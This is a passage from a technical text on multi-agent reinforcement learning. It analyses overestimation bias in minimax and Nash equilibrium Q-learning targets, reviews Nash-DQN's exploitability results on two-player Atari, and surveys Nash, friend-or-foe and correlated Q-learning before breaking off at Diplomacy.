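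Suppose the agent has m actions, the opponent has n, and the errors are independent draws from one distribution symmetric about 0. If the opponent has only one action, the value is the maximum of m noisy numbers, which is too high on average. If the agent has only one, the value is the minimum of n noisy numbers, which is too low on average. With two numbers and errors uniform on [−1, 1], these biases are +1/3 and −1/3.

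### Why the two effects cancel in a square game

When both players have the same number of actions, the average value is exactly 0. Let E be the table of errors. Exchange the players by turning rows into columns, and reverse every sign because one player's gain is the other's loss. The new table, −Eᵀ, is the same game from the opponent's side, so

val(−Eᵀ) = −val(E).

For example, the table with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1) has the value 1/7. The exchange gives the table with rows (−3, 2) and (1, −1), which has the value −1/7.

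Reversing the sign of a symmetric error leaves its distribution unchanged. Moving the errors to other cells makes no difference either, since they all come from the same distribution. The tables E and −Eᵀ are therefore equally likely to take any given form, and their values have the same average:

E[val(E)] = E[val(−Eᵀ)] = −E[val(E)].

Only 0 equals its own negative. Cosson and Massoulié (2026) note this symmetry in *The value of random zero-sum games* before their main results.

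The argument also covers some games whose payoffs are not pure noise. In matching pennies, exchanging the players and reversing the signs of the payoffs gives the original table with its columns swapped. Swapping columns does not change the game's value, so independent symmetric noise does not bias it.

### Five operators on the same noise

The table below gives the average error of five backup operators when all true payoffs are 0 and the estimation errors are uniform on [−1, 1]. The first row describes a plain DQN, with one noisy estimate for each of the agent's own actions. The last column gives the long-run error in the two-by-two case if every backup adds fresh noise and γ = 0.99.

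| Operator | 2 × 2 | 5 × 5 | 18 × 18 | Limit for 2 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over own actions | +1/3 | +0.67 | +0.89 | +33.0 |
| Maximum over all cells | +3/5 | +0.92 | +0.99 | +59.4 |
| Pure max-min | −1/15 | −0.30 | −0.65 | −6.6 |
| Pure min-max | +1/15 | +0.30 | +0.65 | +6.6 |
| Value of the game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pure max-min gives the same −1/15 as Maxmin Q-learning with two actions and two networks, and pure min-max again has the opposite bias.

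All three game operators agree if the table has a saddle point, a cell that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. Neither player then gains by mixing. Cover (1966), in *The Probability That a Random Game Is Unfair*, cites a formula for how often this happens with independent continuous errors:

m! n! / (m + n − 1)!

The probability that a random game has a pure saddle point is 2/3 when each player has two actions, 4 per cent with five, and about four in a billion with 18. Mixing therefore matters in almost every large random game. In a game of pure noise, the pure max-min target in Phillips's pseudocode would underestimate the value, and the error would grow with the number of actions.

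### How far a single target strays

An operator whose errors average to zero can still be far off in any one target. Cosson and Massoulié proved that for an n-by-n table of independent standard Gaussian errors, the standard deviation of the game's value is of order 1/n. Simulations in the 1980s had suggested this rate.

The first half of the proof shows that the value's standard deviation is at least 1/n. Adding the same amount to every payoff adds that amount to the value, so the value is the average of all n² errors plus the value of the game left after subtracting that average from every payoff. With Gaussian errors these two parts are independent, so the value varies at least as much as the average, which has a standard deviation of 1/n. For the second half, Cosson and Massoulié showed that values much larger than 1/n are rare by comparing the game with a simpler one built from two random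 vectors, one for each player. That step relies on the errors being Gaussian, although their simulations with entries of +1 and −1 gave the same rate.

Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, removed the Gaussian assumption. For any fixed symmetric distribution with a finite standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of the value approaches

πσ/(2n).

When each player has 18 actions, this is about 0.09σ, where σ is the typical error in a single payoff. The largest of 18 independent Gaussian errors, by contrast, averages 1.82σ. Zhou also proved that in a large game of this kind, each player's equilibrium strategy uses about half of the available actions. The value therefore averages over many errors instead of depending on one extreme estimate.

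### When one player has more actions

When the players have unequal numbers of actions, the noise favours the one with more. Cover found that if the player has m actions and the opponent has n, the probability that the game's value is positive equals the probability of getting at most m − 1 heads in m + n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With two actions against one, this is 3/4, the chance that at least one of two errors is positive. It is 75 per cent with six actions against four, and 96 per cent with 18 against nine.

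Cover's proof starts from one table and reverses the signs of whole rows and columns in every possible combination. If the errors are independent and symmetric, all these versions are equally likely. A geometric theorem then gives the number of versions with a positive value. This number is the same for every starting table, except for special cases that continuous errors almost never produce. The errors can differ in size from cell to cell.

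The size of the advantage depends on how unequal the players' numbers of actions are. Cosson and Massoulié showed that if one player has n actions and the other has n + λ√n, the value shifts towards the second player by an amount of order λ/n, which is comparable to the random variation from one table to the next. If one player has more than twice as many actions as the other, the advantage is almost always at least of order 1/√n, where n is the smaller number of actions.

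Zhou's formula for slightly unequal numbers of actions implies that, with 21 actions for the agent and 15 for the opponent, the value is too high by about 0.09σ on average. The value's standard deviation is roughly the same size. This bias is small for a single target, but with γ = 0.99 compounding can multiply it by 99.

### Bounds for errors of any kind

The results so far require independent, symmetric errors. A weaker guarantee holds whenever every estimated payoff Q̂(a,o) is within ε of the true payoff Q(a,o). For a mixed strategy π, let g(π) be the payoff that it really guarantees,

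g(π) = min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(a,o),

and let ĝ(π) be the same quantity computed from the estimates.

As in the proof that the value of a game is a non-expansion, the guarantee of any fixed strategy is then wrong by at most ε, and so is the largest guarantee, which is the value:

|ĝ(π) − g(π)| ≤ ε for every π, and |val Q̂ − val Q| ≤ ε.

Let π̂ be the strategy that the agent computes, so that ĝ(π̂) = val Q̂. Then

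g(π̂) ≥ ĝ(π̂) − ε = val Q̂ − ε ≥ val Q − 2ε.

The computed strategy therefore guarantees at least the true value minus 2ε. The agent can lose ε because it underrates the best strategy and another ε because it overrates the one it chooses. It can lose the full 2ε even when the opponent has only one action. If the agent's two actions are worth 2ε and 0, and it estimates both at ε, it may choose the worse one.

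Over a long game these losses add up. If all estimates are within δ of the equilibrium values, playing the computed strategy in every state loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Fitting errors of up to ε in each backup can build up to δ = ε/(1 − γ), which makes the bound 2ε/(1 − γ)². The same power of 1 − γ appears in the error bound that Fan and colleagues proved for Minimax-DQN. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 200, which is too large to be informative when rewards are at most 1.

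An unbiased value estimate can still be higher than what the computed strategy earns. Suppose an agent estimates the payoffs of matching pennies with independent errors, uniform on [−0.3, 0.3]. The estimated value averages 0, the correct value. But the errors push the computed strategy away from an even mixture, and a best-responding opponent would win about 0.07 a round from it on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the estimate is correct on average for the best possible strategy but too high for the one the agent has chosen. If the opponent computes its own strategy from the same noisy table, the two players' mistakes cancel on average and the agent earns 0.

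### How a bias returns

When the true payoffs differ, the bias depends on how many reasonable choices each player has, so giving both players the same number of actions does not always remove it. Suppose the agent's two rows are both (0, 5), and errors are again uniform on [−1, 1]. The opponent always plays the first column, so the value is the larger of the two estimates in that column. Its average is +1/3, as for a plain DQN. If the rows are instead (0, 0) and (−5, −5), the agent always plays the first row, the value is the smaller of the two estimates in that row, and the bias is −1/3.

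In the stage game from the previous section, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1), both players play both of their actions with positive probability at equilibrium. Errors of the same size bias the game's value by only about −0.003.

Correlated errors can restore the full overestimation bias even in a game of pure noise. Suppose the network makes the same error for every cell in a row, so that it misjudges an action of the agent by the same amount whatever the opponent does. The opponent's choice then has no effect on the estimates, and the value is the largest row error. Errors shared within columns instead bias the value downward. A network could make row-wide errors in states where it has learned to use the agent's action in its predictions but not yet the opponent's.

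Rarely tried actions are another source of bias. Suppose the opponent seldom plays right. The estimates for left are then almost exactly 0, while each estimate for right is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If both estimates for right are −1, the value is −1. In the other three cases, the agent has a row with an estimate of +1 against right and about 0 against left. The opponent's best reply is left, so the value is about 0. The average is therefore about −1/4. If instead the agent seldom played its second row, the average would be about +1/4.

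These examples are consistent with Cover's result, because the value is still positive half the time when small symmetric errors are left in the well-known cells. But in the first example the positive values are tiny and some of the negative ones are close to −1.

Further play does not correct all such errors. The agent plays a row that looks too good and so discovers the error, but the opponent avoids a column that looks too good for the agent, so the estimates for that column can stay too high. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), which introduced Nash-DQN, both players follow the computed equilibrium except in a fraction ε of steps, when they choose a pair of actions uniformly at random. If ε is 0.05 and each player has 18 actions, this exploration tries a given pair about once in 6,500 steps across all states.

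An opponent outside the learner's control can also withhold data. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, give the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who never plays rock, so the other player never observes a payoff against rock. They measure how far an agent falls short of the value of the game in total over T rounds. An agent that always plays the equilibrium of its estimated payoff table can have a shortfall of order √T, even in a two-by-two game where it sees a noisy sample of every payoff in every round.

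The 2ε bound suggests why. After t rounds, the average of t samples has an error of about 1/√t, and losses of this size add up to order √T over T rounds. Maiti and colleagues improved on this rate with an algorithm that also uses the opponent's observed actions. Its shortfall grows only as a power of log T, with constants that depend on the game.

### Evidence from trained networks

In a zero-sum game, two players' true values against each other sum to zero, so they cannot both be positive. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two separate DQNs against each other in Pong, and both networks predicted positive future rewards in most situations.

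These were ordinary maximum targets, and noise may explain only part of the optimism. Each target assumes that the agent will act greedily from then on, while the opponent in the data took at least 5 per cent of its actions at random. High estimates for both players were therefore partly justified. The same check would not work for Minimax-DQN, which stores one table for both players, so their estimated values always add up to zero. One would instead have to compare its predictions with the returns that follow.

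Such measurements seem to be rare for deep equilibrium targets, if they exist at all, and double-estimator versions of these targets also seem rare. The closest work is on other multi-agent methods. *Weighted Double Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Cooperative Environments* (2018) studies agents that share a goal, and *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) studies pairs of critics.

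A double estimator for games would also behave differently from the original. Nash-DQN computes both players' strategies from its target network. By analogy with Double DQN, one could compute them from the online network and evaluate them with the target network. If the two networks had independent, unbiased errors, the resulting target would on average equal the true payoff when both players use the computed strategies. In a one-player task, a wrong choice can only lower this average, but in a game the opponent's mistakes can also raise it, so the target could be too high or too low.

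## Nash-DQN on two-player Atari: how exploitable the learned play is

Fan and colleagues proved a bound on how exploitable Minimax-DQN's play can be, but they never ran the algorithm. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies in Two-Player Atari*, trained networks on the same kind of target and then measured how much a new opponent could win from them. They present their algorithm, Nash-DQN, as new, but it mainly adds a way of collecting data and a set of experiments to Minimax-DQN. An unrelated algorithm, also called Nash-DQN, approximates the effect of the agents' actions by a quadratic function. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Greenhouse Gas Offset Credit Markets* (2025) uses it to model trading.

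### One network for both players

Nash-DQN uses a single Q-network to play both sides of a zero-sum game. As in Minimax-DQN, the network outputs a value for every pair of actions, and each target includes the value of the stage game that the target network predicts at the next state. Nash-DQN also specifies how the two players fill the replay buffer. With probability ε, they take a random pair of actions. Otherwise, the algorithm solves the stage game that the Q-network predicts for the current state and draws each player's action from that player's equilibrium strategy, so it solves stage games to choose actions as well as to compute targets.

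Random action pairs are the main way that training tests actions the computed equilibrium wrongly avoids. In the video games, the probability of choosing a random pair, ε, started at 1 and fell slowly, so about 37 per cent of the pairs were still random after five million steps.

### The exploiter variant

A variant called Nash-DQN-Exploiter chooses the opponent's actions differently. It trains a second network, Q̃, to estimate what happens when the main agent plays its current strategy and the opponent responds as well as possible. During data collection, the main agent still draws its action from its equilibrium strategy π, but the opponent plays the action o that minimises

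Σₐ π(a) Q̃(s,a,o).

The stage game from the section on Minimax-DQN has rows (3, −1) and (−2, 1). If the main agent mixes evenly, it earns 0.5 against left and 0 against right, so an exploiter with correct estimates plays right.

The exploiter's own target is

ỹ = r + γ minₒ Σₐ π(a) Q̃(s′,a,o),

where π is now the main agent's strategy at s′. The main network's target stays the same, so the exploiter influences it only through the data. The aim is to steer the game into situations that the main agent handles badly, where it can then learn to do better.

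Both networks learn from one replay buffer, so the exploiter can reveal a weakness only if the two networks make different errors. The exploiter's target also takes a minimum over noisy estimates, which tends to inflate the exploiter's expected return, just as the maximum in DQN tends to inflate the agent's.

### What the tabular theory guarantees

The theorem behind Nash-DQN applies to the tabular versions of both algorithms with a different exploration rule, optimistic exploration, in which each player gives a bonus to actions whose results are still uncertain. With probability at least 1 − δ, these versions find strategies within any chosen distance d of equilibrium. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, 1/(1 − γ), 1/d and log(1/δ).

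Ding and colleagues took this result from earlier work on games with a fixed number of steps. To extend it to discounted games, they cut the game off after H steps. With rewards of at most 1, everything after that point is worth at most γᴴ/(1 − γ), which is no more than d/2 if

H = ln(2/((1 − γ)d)) / (1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, H is about 760. The best action can depend on how many steps remain, so the table also needs a separate entry for each step.

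The experiments used ε-greedy exploration without bonuses. The guarantee therefore does not cover them, even where the learner used a table.

### Baselines that keep the maximum

Nash-DQN competed with four methods that use a DQN to learn best responses. While one player learns, the other's policy is fixed, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP and the maximum is the right operator. These methods account for the opponent between rounds of training, when they choose which policy to learn against:

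- Self-play trains each player in turn against the other's latest policy.
- Fictitious self-play trains each player against an even mixture of all the other's past policies.
- Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) trains a second network to imitate a player's average past behaviour, and the other player learns to beat that network.
- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) play all the policies found so far against each other, solve the resulting payoff table, and train a new policy against the equilibrium mixture.

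Fictitious self-play and PSRO are population-based methods because they keep a growing collection of policies. Both treat a whole policy as a single move in a game, so the number of possible moves can be enormous. With three states, three actions and three steps, a player has 3⁹ = 19,683 deterministic policies. With six of each, the player has 6³⁶, or about 10²⁸.

### Testing the test on small games

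To measure exploitability, Ding and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a fresh DQN, the exploiter, to beat it. The policy's score is the peak of the exploiter's smoothed return curve, so lower is better. Littman used the same idea in 1994, training challengers against fixed policies.

The score is too low if the exploiter fails to find the best response. Picking the highest point on a noisy curve pushes the score up, through the same maximisation bias that affects DQN.

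Two randomly generated games provided a check because their true equilibria are known. One had three states, three actions per player and three steps, and the other had six of each. Ding's 2026 thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the scores after subtracting what the exploiter would earn at equilibrium:

| Policy | Small game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.38 | 0.69 |
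| NFSP | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| PSRO | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Nash-DQN-Exploiter | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| True equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.08 |

The true equilibrium has an exploitability of 0, so the test was accurate to within about 0.1 for that policy. Each score averages 1,000 episodes and has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. Nash-DQN's lead over PSRO is therefore within the noise in the small game but clear in the larger one.

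Ding and colleagues also ran versions without neural networks and computed their exploitability exactly. The equilibrium methods again improved faster than the others, especially in the larger game, as one would expect if the number of policies slows the population-based methods down.

### Six video games

The main experiment used five two-player Atari games and SlimeVolley, a simple volleyball game. Each method trained for 50,000 episodes, and each exploiter for 10,000. These are the exploiters' average scores:

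| Game | Self-play | Fictitious self-play | NFSP | PSRO | Nash-DQN | Nash-DQN-Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 68.89 | 89.30 | 27.63 | 85.20 | −74.57 | 36.92 |
| Double Dunk | 5.75 | 6.03 | 2.61 | 6.95 | −0.25 | 1.76 |
| Pong | 4.84 | 5.34 | 3.59 | 5.02 | −1.72 | 0.43 |
| Tennis | 4.35 | 2.87 | 3.11 | 3.48 | −0.35 | 1.88 |
| Surround | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
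| SlimeVolley | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.58 | −0.03 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

Nash-DQN has the lowest exploitability score in all five Atari games. In Pong, the exploiter beat the best baseline by 3.59 points but lost to Nash-DQN by 1.72. In Surround, the exploiter beat Nash-DQN by 1.03 and NFSP by 1.32, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Nash-DQN does not have the lowest score in SlimeVolley, where the variation between runs is also larger than most of the differences between methods.

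The exploiter variant, which is meant to steer the data towards the main agent's weaknesses, did worse than plain Nash-DQN in every Atari game, and in Boxing it also did worse than NFSP. This may be because the exploiter's early estimates are poor, so it leads the game into situations that a good opponent would never choose.

In Boxing, self-play sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner and avoided all contact. This can work against an opponent that never learns to reach the corner, but the exploiter learned to reach it and then scored heavily. Nash-DQN's agents usually approached the exploiter and fought.

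The exact scores are uncertain. They are described as the best models' scores in the paper's main text, but they are labeled averages in the appendix, which lists different scores for the best models. Neither description fits every game. Nash-DQN's best-model score in the appendix is lower than its main-text score for Pong, at −3.34, but higher for Boxing, at −55.47, and the best model cannot have a higher score than the average. The Boxing score in the thesis is −90.25. Nash-DQN leads in the five Atari games but not in SlimeVolley in all three sets of results, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the gaps.

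### What a negative score means

These games are symmetric, so their value is 0. A perfect exploiter would average at least 0, because it could play the equilibrium strategy. Nash-DQN's score of −1.72 in Pong therefore means the exploiter averaged at least 1.72 points less than a best response would.

The positive scores are stronger evidence than the negative ones. If an exploiter beats a policy by 3.59 points on average, the policy's exploitability is at least about 3.59. A negative score gives no useful lower bound, because exploitability is never below 0. In Boxing, the exploiter started from scratch against an aggressive opponent and was still losing by about 75 points at its best. A strong policy with a weakness that the exploiter never found could have produced the same result.

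Ding and colleagues partly addressed this by training exploiters five times as long on five of the games. Nash-DQN and its variant remained hard to exploit in four of them but not in Double Dunk, so that game's negative score in the table came at least partly from stopping the exploiter too early.

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured how much exploitability a learned exploiter can miss. Its exploiter combined a neural network with tree search and had access to the opponent's policy during the search. In two small games, Leduc poker and liar's dice, it found between 86 and 97 per cent of the true exploitability. In a much larger poker game, it found 99 per cent for a player who acts at random but only 69 per cent for one who always calls. Ding and colleagues' exploiter had neither search nor access to the opponent's policy, so it could easily miss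 more in a video game than it did in the small random games.

Timbers and colleagues also suggest judging an agent by how much training an exploiter needs to beat it. By that measure, Nash-DQN's results are impressive even if its policies are far from equilibrium, because the same exploiter, given the same training, easily beat most of the baselines.

In fighting games, an agent can win most of its matches and still be far from equilibrium. In another chapter of the thesis, first published in 2024, Ding and co-authors compared five multi-agent methods on Street Fighter II, played from screen images. League training, the method behind the StarCraft program AlphaStar, produced the highest-rated player on the left side of the screen after about 650 million steps. An exploiter, a new agent trained to beat that player, still won 94 per cent of their games. Across all five methods, exploiters won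 between 88 and 100 per cent of games. Human players could also win fairly consistently by defending and timing low kicks. The comparison did not include Nash-DQN.

### Shortened games and weak baselines

To save computation, Ding and colleagues ended every game after 300 steps, in both training and testing. A full game of Pong goes to 21 points, but none of the average margins in the table exceeds 5.34. A strategy that is safe for 300 steps may have weaknesses that appear only later. In their one full-length experiment, on Boxing, Nash-DQN was again the hardest to exploit.

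The networks also take the Atari console's memory as input instead of the screen. This removes the task of finding the players and the ball in an image, so the results do not show that Nash-DQN can learn from pixels as the original DQN did.

The time limit may have harmed some baselines more than Nash-DQN. In self-play, fictitious self-play and PSRO, the learning player has to beat its opponent by a set margin before the other player gets its turn to learn. The published margins look too high for such short games:

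| Game | Margin needed to end a round | Highest average exploiter score in any published table |
|---|---|---|
| Double Dunk | 15 | 7.3 |
| Pong | 10 | 5.3 |
| Tennis | 7 | 4.4 |
| Surround | 3 | 1.8 |

These three methods may have trained very few policies in these games, unless another rule also ended the rounds. NFSP uses no such margin and was the best baseline in three of the four games.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) compared final exploitability in board games with hidden moves. PSRO was largely uncompetitive, and NFSP usually did worse than generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to increase reward. These games differ from Atari, but the results suggest that NFSP and PSRO are fairly weak baselines.

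None of these experiments measures overestimation. Nash-DQN could be hard to exploit and still predict returns that are too high, or be easy to exploit without overestimating returns. Symmetric games would allow a simple partial check, because the network's value for the starting state should be 0, but Ding and colleagues report only the exploiters' results.

### The cost of the solver

Nash-DQN spends much of its computing time on solving stage games. Ding and colleagues timed several solvers on random tables with six actions per player, using a laptop:

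| Solver | Time per table | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ECOS | 1.5 ms | None found |
| Nashpy, one equilibrium | 1.6 ms | Fails on some tables |
| Multiplicative weights | 8 ms | Less accurate |
| PuLP | 20 ms | None found |
| Nashpy, all equilibria | 751 ms | None found |

They chose ECOS, a general optimisation package. Reliability matters because a neural network can output any table, including ones on which some solvers fail.

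The multiplicative-weights method starts with a mixed strategy for each player and repeatedly raises the probabilities of actions that do well against the other player's current strategy. It can process a whole batch in parallel, and with few repetitions it is faster than ECOS. But few repetitions give only an approximate solution, and Ding and colleagues found that accuracy was critical in long video games, possibly because bootstrapping compounds the error in each backup.

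Each batch in the video games had 128 transitions, so each learning step called the solver 128 times, plus once to choose the actions. At 1.5 milliseconds per call, this takes about 0.19 seconds. With one update per step and no parallel computation, the solver alone would take about 34 days over the longest runs, which have 15 million steps. The experiments ran on a server with 192 processor cores, which can share this work. The trained agent also needs the solver for every move because it has no separate policy network.

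### Later versions

More recent methods train a policy network to imitate the equilibrium, so the agent can act without a solver. Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, also replaced the equilibrium value in the target with an average of the next state's payoffs over the two players' current policies. If both players mix evenly in the worked stage game, this average is 0.25 instead of the equilibrium value of 1/7. The policy networks learn to imitate the solver's strategies.

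Xie and colleagues made this change because they consider equilibrium targets too volatile early in training. Equilibrium strategies can jump after a small change in the payoffs, but the value of a zero-sum game changes by no more than the largest payoff change, so it is unclear how much of the volatility comes from the equilibrium operator. Their defender steadily improved against an attacking program called B-line, which is weaker evidence of robustness than a test against a newly trained exploiter would be.

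*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) extends AlphaZero's tree search to zero-sum games with simultaneous moves. It defines distance from equilibrium as the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone.

With more than two players, the size of the payoff table becomes a problem. *DNQ* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated auctions in which each bidder has a limited budget. With four bidders and 16 possible bids, a complete table contains 4 × 16⁴ = 262,144 payoffs per state. The paper's faster method treats each pair of bidders as playing a separate zero-sum game and averages the resulting strategies. This requires only six tables of 256 payoffs. Training took about 20 hours for 87 rounds with complete tables, and 40 minutes for 200 rounds with pairs.

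DNQ stands for Deep Nash Q-Network, but its payoffs include only the immediate reward for winning the current auction. The target contains no value for the next state, so the solver doesn't account for the benefit of saving money for later auctions. Xie and colleagues compared the two methods by prediction error, training time, policy randomness and the share of the budget spent. None of these measures how much a bidder could gain by changing its strategy.

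## Diplomacy: equilibrium targets with many players and actions

Payoff tables grow quickly as players join a game, which makes an equilibrium target harder to compute. The learner also has to select an equilibrium, since different equilibria can give different payoffs. This second problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria give the same payoffs and the solver can return any of them.

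### Two learners, two equilibria

Suppose two allies each choose whether to attack in the north or in the south, and an attack succeeds only if both choose the same direction. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's:

| | Player 2 attacks north | Player 2 attacks south |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 attacks north | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 attacks south | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Attacking north together is an equilibrium, and so is attacking south together. In a mixed equilibrium, player 1 attacks north with probability 3/5 and player 2 with probability 2/5, and each earns 1.2 on average.

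Suppose two separate learners compute targets for a move that leads to this state, with γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward. If learner 1 selects the northern equilibrium and learner 2 the southern one, each values the state at 3 and gets a target of 2.7. Both would turn down a guaranteed payoff of 2 to reach the state. Learner 1 then attacks north, learner 2 attacks south, and both earn 0. If they repeat this game forever, each estimate approaches 30 while the actual return stays at 0. Noise does not cause this overestimation, because every payoff in the table is exact.

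A shared selection rule helps only if the learners' estimates also agree. Suppose both learners select the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. The north and south equilibria tie at 5, so an error of 0.01 in one cell can determine which is selected, and two learners with slightly different errors may still disagree. If the error changes the selection from north to south, player 1's value drops from 3 to 2. The operator is therefore not a non-expansion, and the convergence argument used for the maximum and for zero-sum games does not apply.

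### Nash Q-learning

Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended minimax Q-learning to games of this kind. A learner needs everyone's payoffs to compute an equilibrium, so it keeps a table of action values for each player and has to observe the other players' rewards. The target for player i is

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Σₐ σ(a) Qᵢ(s′,a),

where a is a joint action, with one action per player, and σ(a) is its probability under the selected Nash equilibrium of the stage game at s′. With one player this is the ordinary Q-learning target, and with two players in a zero-sum game it is the minimax target.

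Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium of a general game. For two players, *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games* (2023) suggests the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which moves from one candidate solution to the next until it reaches an equilibrium. The equilibrium it finds can depend on where it starts, so an arbitrary solver setting may determine what the agents learn. Rawat warns that agents that select different equilibria for their backups can diverge.

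Hu and Wellman proved that the tables converge under the usual conditions on visits and learning rates, plus a restriction on the stage games. One of two conditions has to hold throughout learning:

- **Global optimum:** every stage game has an equilibrium that gives each player the highest payoff it could get anywhere in the table.
- **Saddle point:** every stage game has an equilibrium in which no player loses if the others deviate.

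The update must also use that equilibrium. With a global optimum, the operator is simply the maximum over joint actions, which is a non-expansion. For saddle points, take two payoff tables Q and Q̂ that differ by at most d, with saddle points σ and τ. Write Qᵢ(x,y) for player i's expected payoff when i plays x and the others play y. Then

Qᵢ(σᵢ,σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Qᵢ(σᵢ,τ₋ᵢ) ≤ Q̂ᵢ(σᵢ,τ₋ᵢ) + d ≤ Q̂ᵢ(τᵢ,τ₋ᵢ) + d.

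The first step holds because player i cannot lose when the others deviate from σ, and the last because i cannot gain by deviating from τ. The same argument with the tables swapped shows that the two values differ by at most d. Setting d to 0 shows that all saddle points of one table give the same payoffs, so it doesn't matter which one is chosen.

The attack game meets neither condition. No equilibrium gives both players 3, and in every equilibrium one player can hurt the other by deviating. The conditions also apply to every estimated table that arises during learning, so we cannot check them from the true game alone.

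The convergence conditions for Nash Q-learning may be stricter than necessary. Hu and Wellman tested the algorithm on two grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, Nash Q-learners were still more likely than ordinary Q-learners to find a jointly optimal path.

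Even correct values may not be enough to play well. *Learning Nash Equilibrium for General-Sum Markov Games from Batch Data* (Pérolat, Strub and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 result by Martin Zinkevich and co-authors showing that, in general-sum Markov games, no algorithm based only on value functions can find a stationary Nash equilibrium, one whose strategies depend only on the current state. Suppose only player 1 acts in some state, and its two actions are equally good. Every mixture of the two is then equally good in the stage game. But player 2's best choice in a different state may depend on that mixture, so perhaps only one mixture belongs to an equilibrium of the whole game.

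Pérolat and colleagues therefore learn the strategies along with the values. For each player, their loss penalises the gap between the player's value and what its best response would earn, and the gap between that value and what its current strategy earns. If both gaps are zero in every state, no player can gain by deviating.

### Friends, foes and a shared signal

A learner can avoid computing Nash equilibria by assuming in advance how the others will behave. Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, used two such assumptions. A friend helps the learner get its best outcome, so the target is

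yᵢ = rᵢ + γ maxₐ Qᵢ(s′,a),

where the maximum is over joint actions. A foe tries to minimise the learner's payoff, so the target is the minimax one, with val for the value of a zero-sum game,

yᵢ = rᵢ + γ val Qᵢ(s′,·,·).

When the learner has several friends and foes, the learner and its friends choose one joint mixed strategy, and the foes choose the joint reply that is worst for the learner.

Both operators are non-expansions, so learning always converges, and each learner needs only its own rewards. But someone has to label each of the other players as a friend or a foe, and the learned values may not describe an equilibrium unless the game has a global optimum (for friends) or a saddle point (for foes). In the attack game, each friend learner estimates a value of 3 and chooses the direction with the highest reward for itself, so both receive 0.

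Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall took another route in 2003 with correlated Q-learning. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal draws a joint action from a distribution σ and tells each player only its own part. No player gains by disobeying. For every player i, recommended action aᵢ and alternative bᵢ, this requires

Σ σ(aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) [ Qᵢ(s′,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s′,bᵢ,a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum is over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ. These constraints are linear in σ, so a linear programme can find a solution. The target has the same form as in Nash Q-learning, with this σ in place of the Nash equilibrium.

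There are usually many correlated equilibria, so a selection rule is still needed. Greenwald and Hall considered the highest total payoff, the highest payoff for the worst-off player, the highest for the best-off player, and each player's own favourite. In the attack game, only the worst-off rule picks a single equilibrium for both players. In that equilibrium, a fair coin decides between north and south, which gives each player 2.5 on average. The other rules leave a tie or assign values that the players cannot both receive.

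| Rule in the attack game | Values learned | Payoffs earned |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, both select north | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Nash, both select the mixed equilibrium | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Nash, each selects its favourite | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Friend | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Foe | 1.2, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.2 |
| Correlated, best for the worst-off player | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

The correlated value can still jump when a payoff changes slightly. Suppose two players earn 3 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Cooperation is then an equilibrium. If the payoff for defecting alone rises to 3.01, defecting becomes better whatever the other player does, and the only equilibrium of either type gives each player 1.

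### Too many actions to list

All these rules need a complete payoff table, which is infeasible to build for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Every turn, all players simultaneously write an order for each of their units, such as moving, holding position or supporting another unit. A player can have up to 17 units with an average of 26 valid orders each, which gives about 10²⁴ possible combinations of orders.

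In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA to play Diplomacy without communication between players. It learned entirely from games against itself. A network with an output for every joint action was impossible, so they used a value network V(s), which predicts one number per player for each state.

This works because the rules of Diplomacy are known and involve no chance. If f(s,a) is the state that follows joint action a, the agent can compute any cell of the stage game by simulating a and evaluating V at the result. The target is

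y = r + γ Σₐ σ(a) V(f(s,a);θ⁻),

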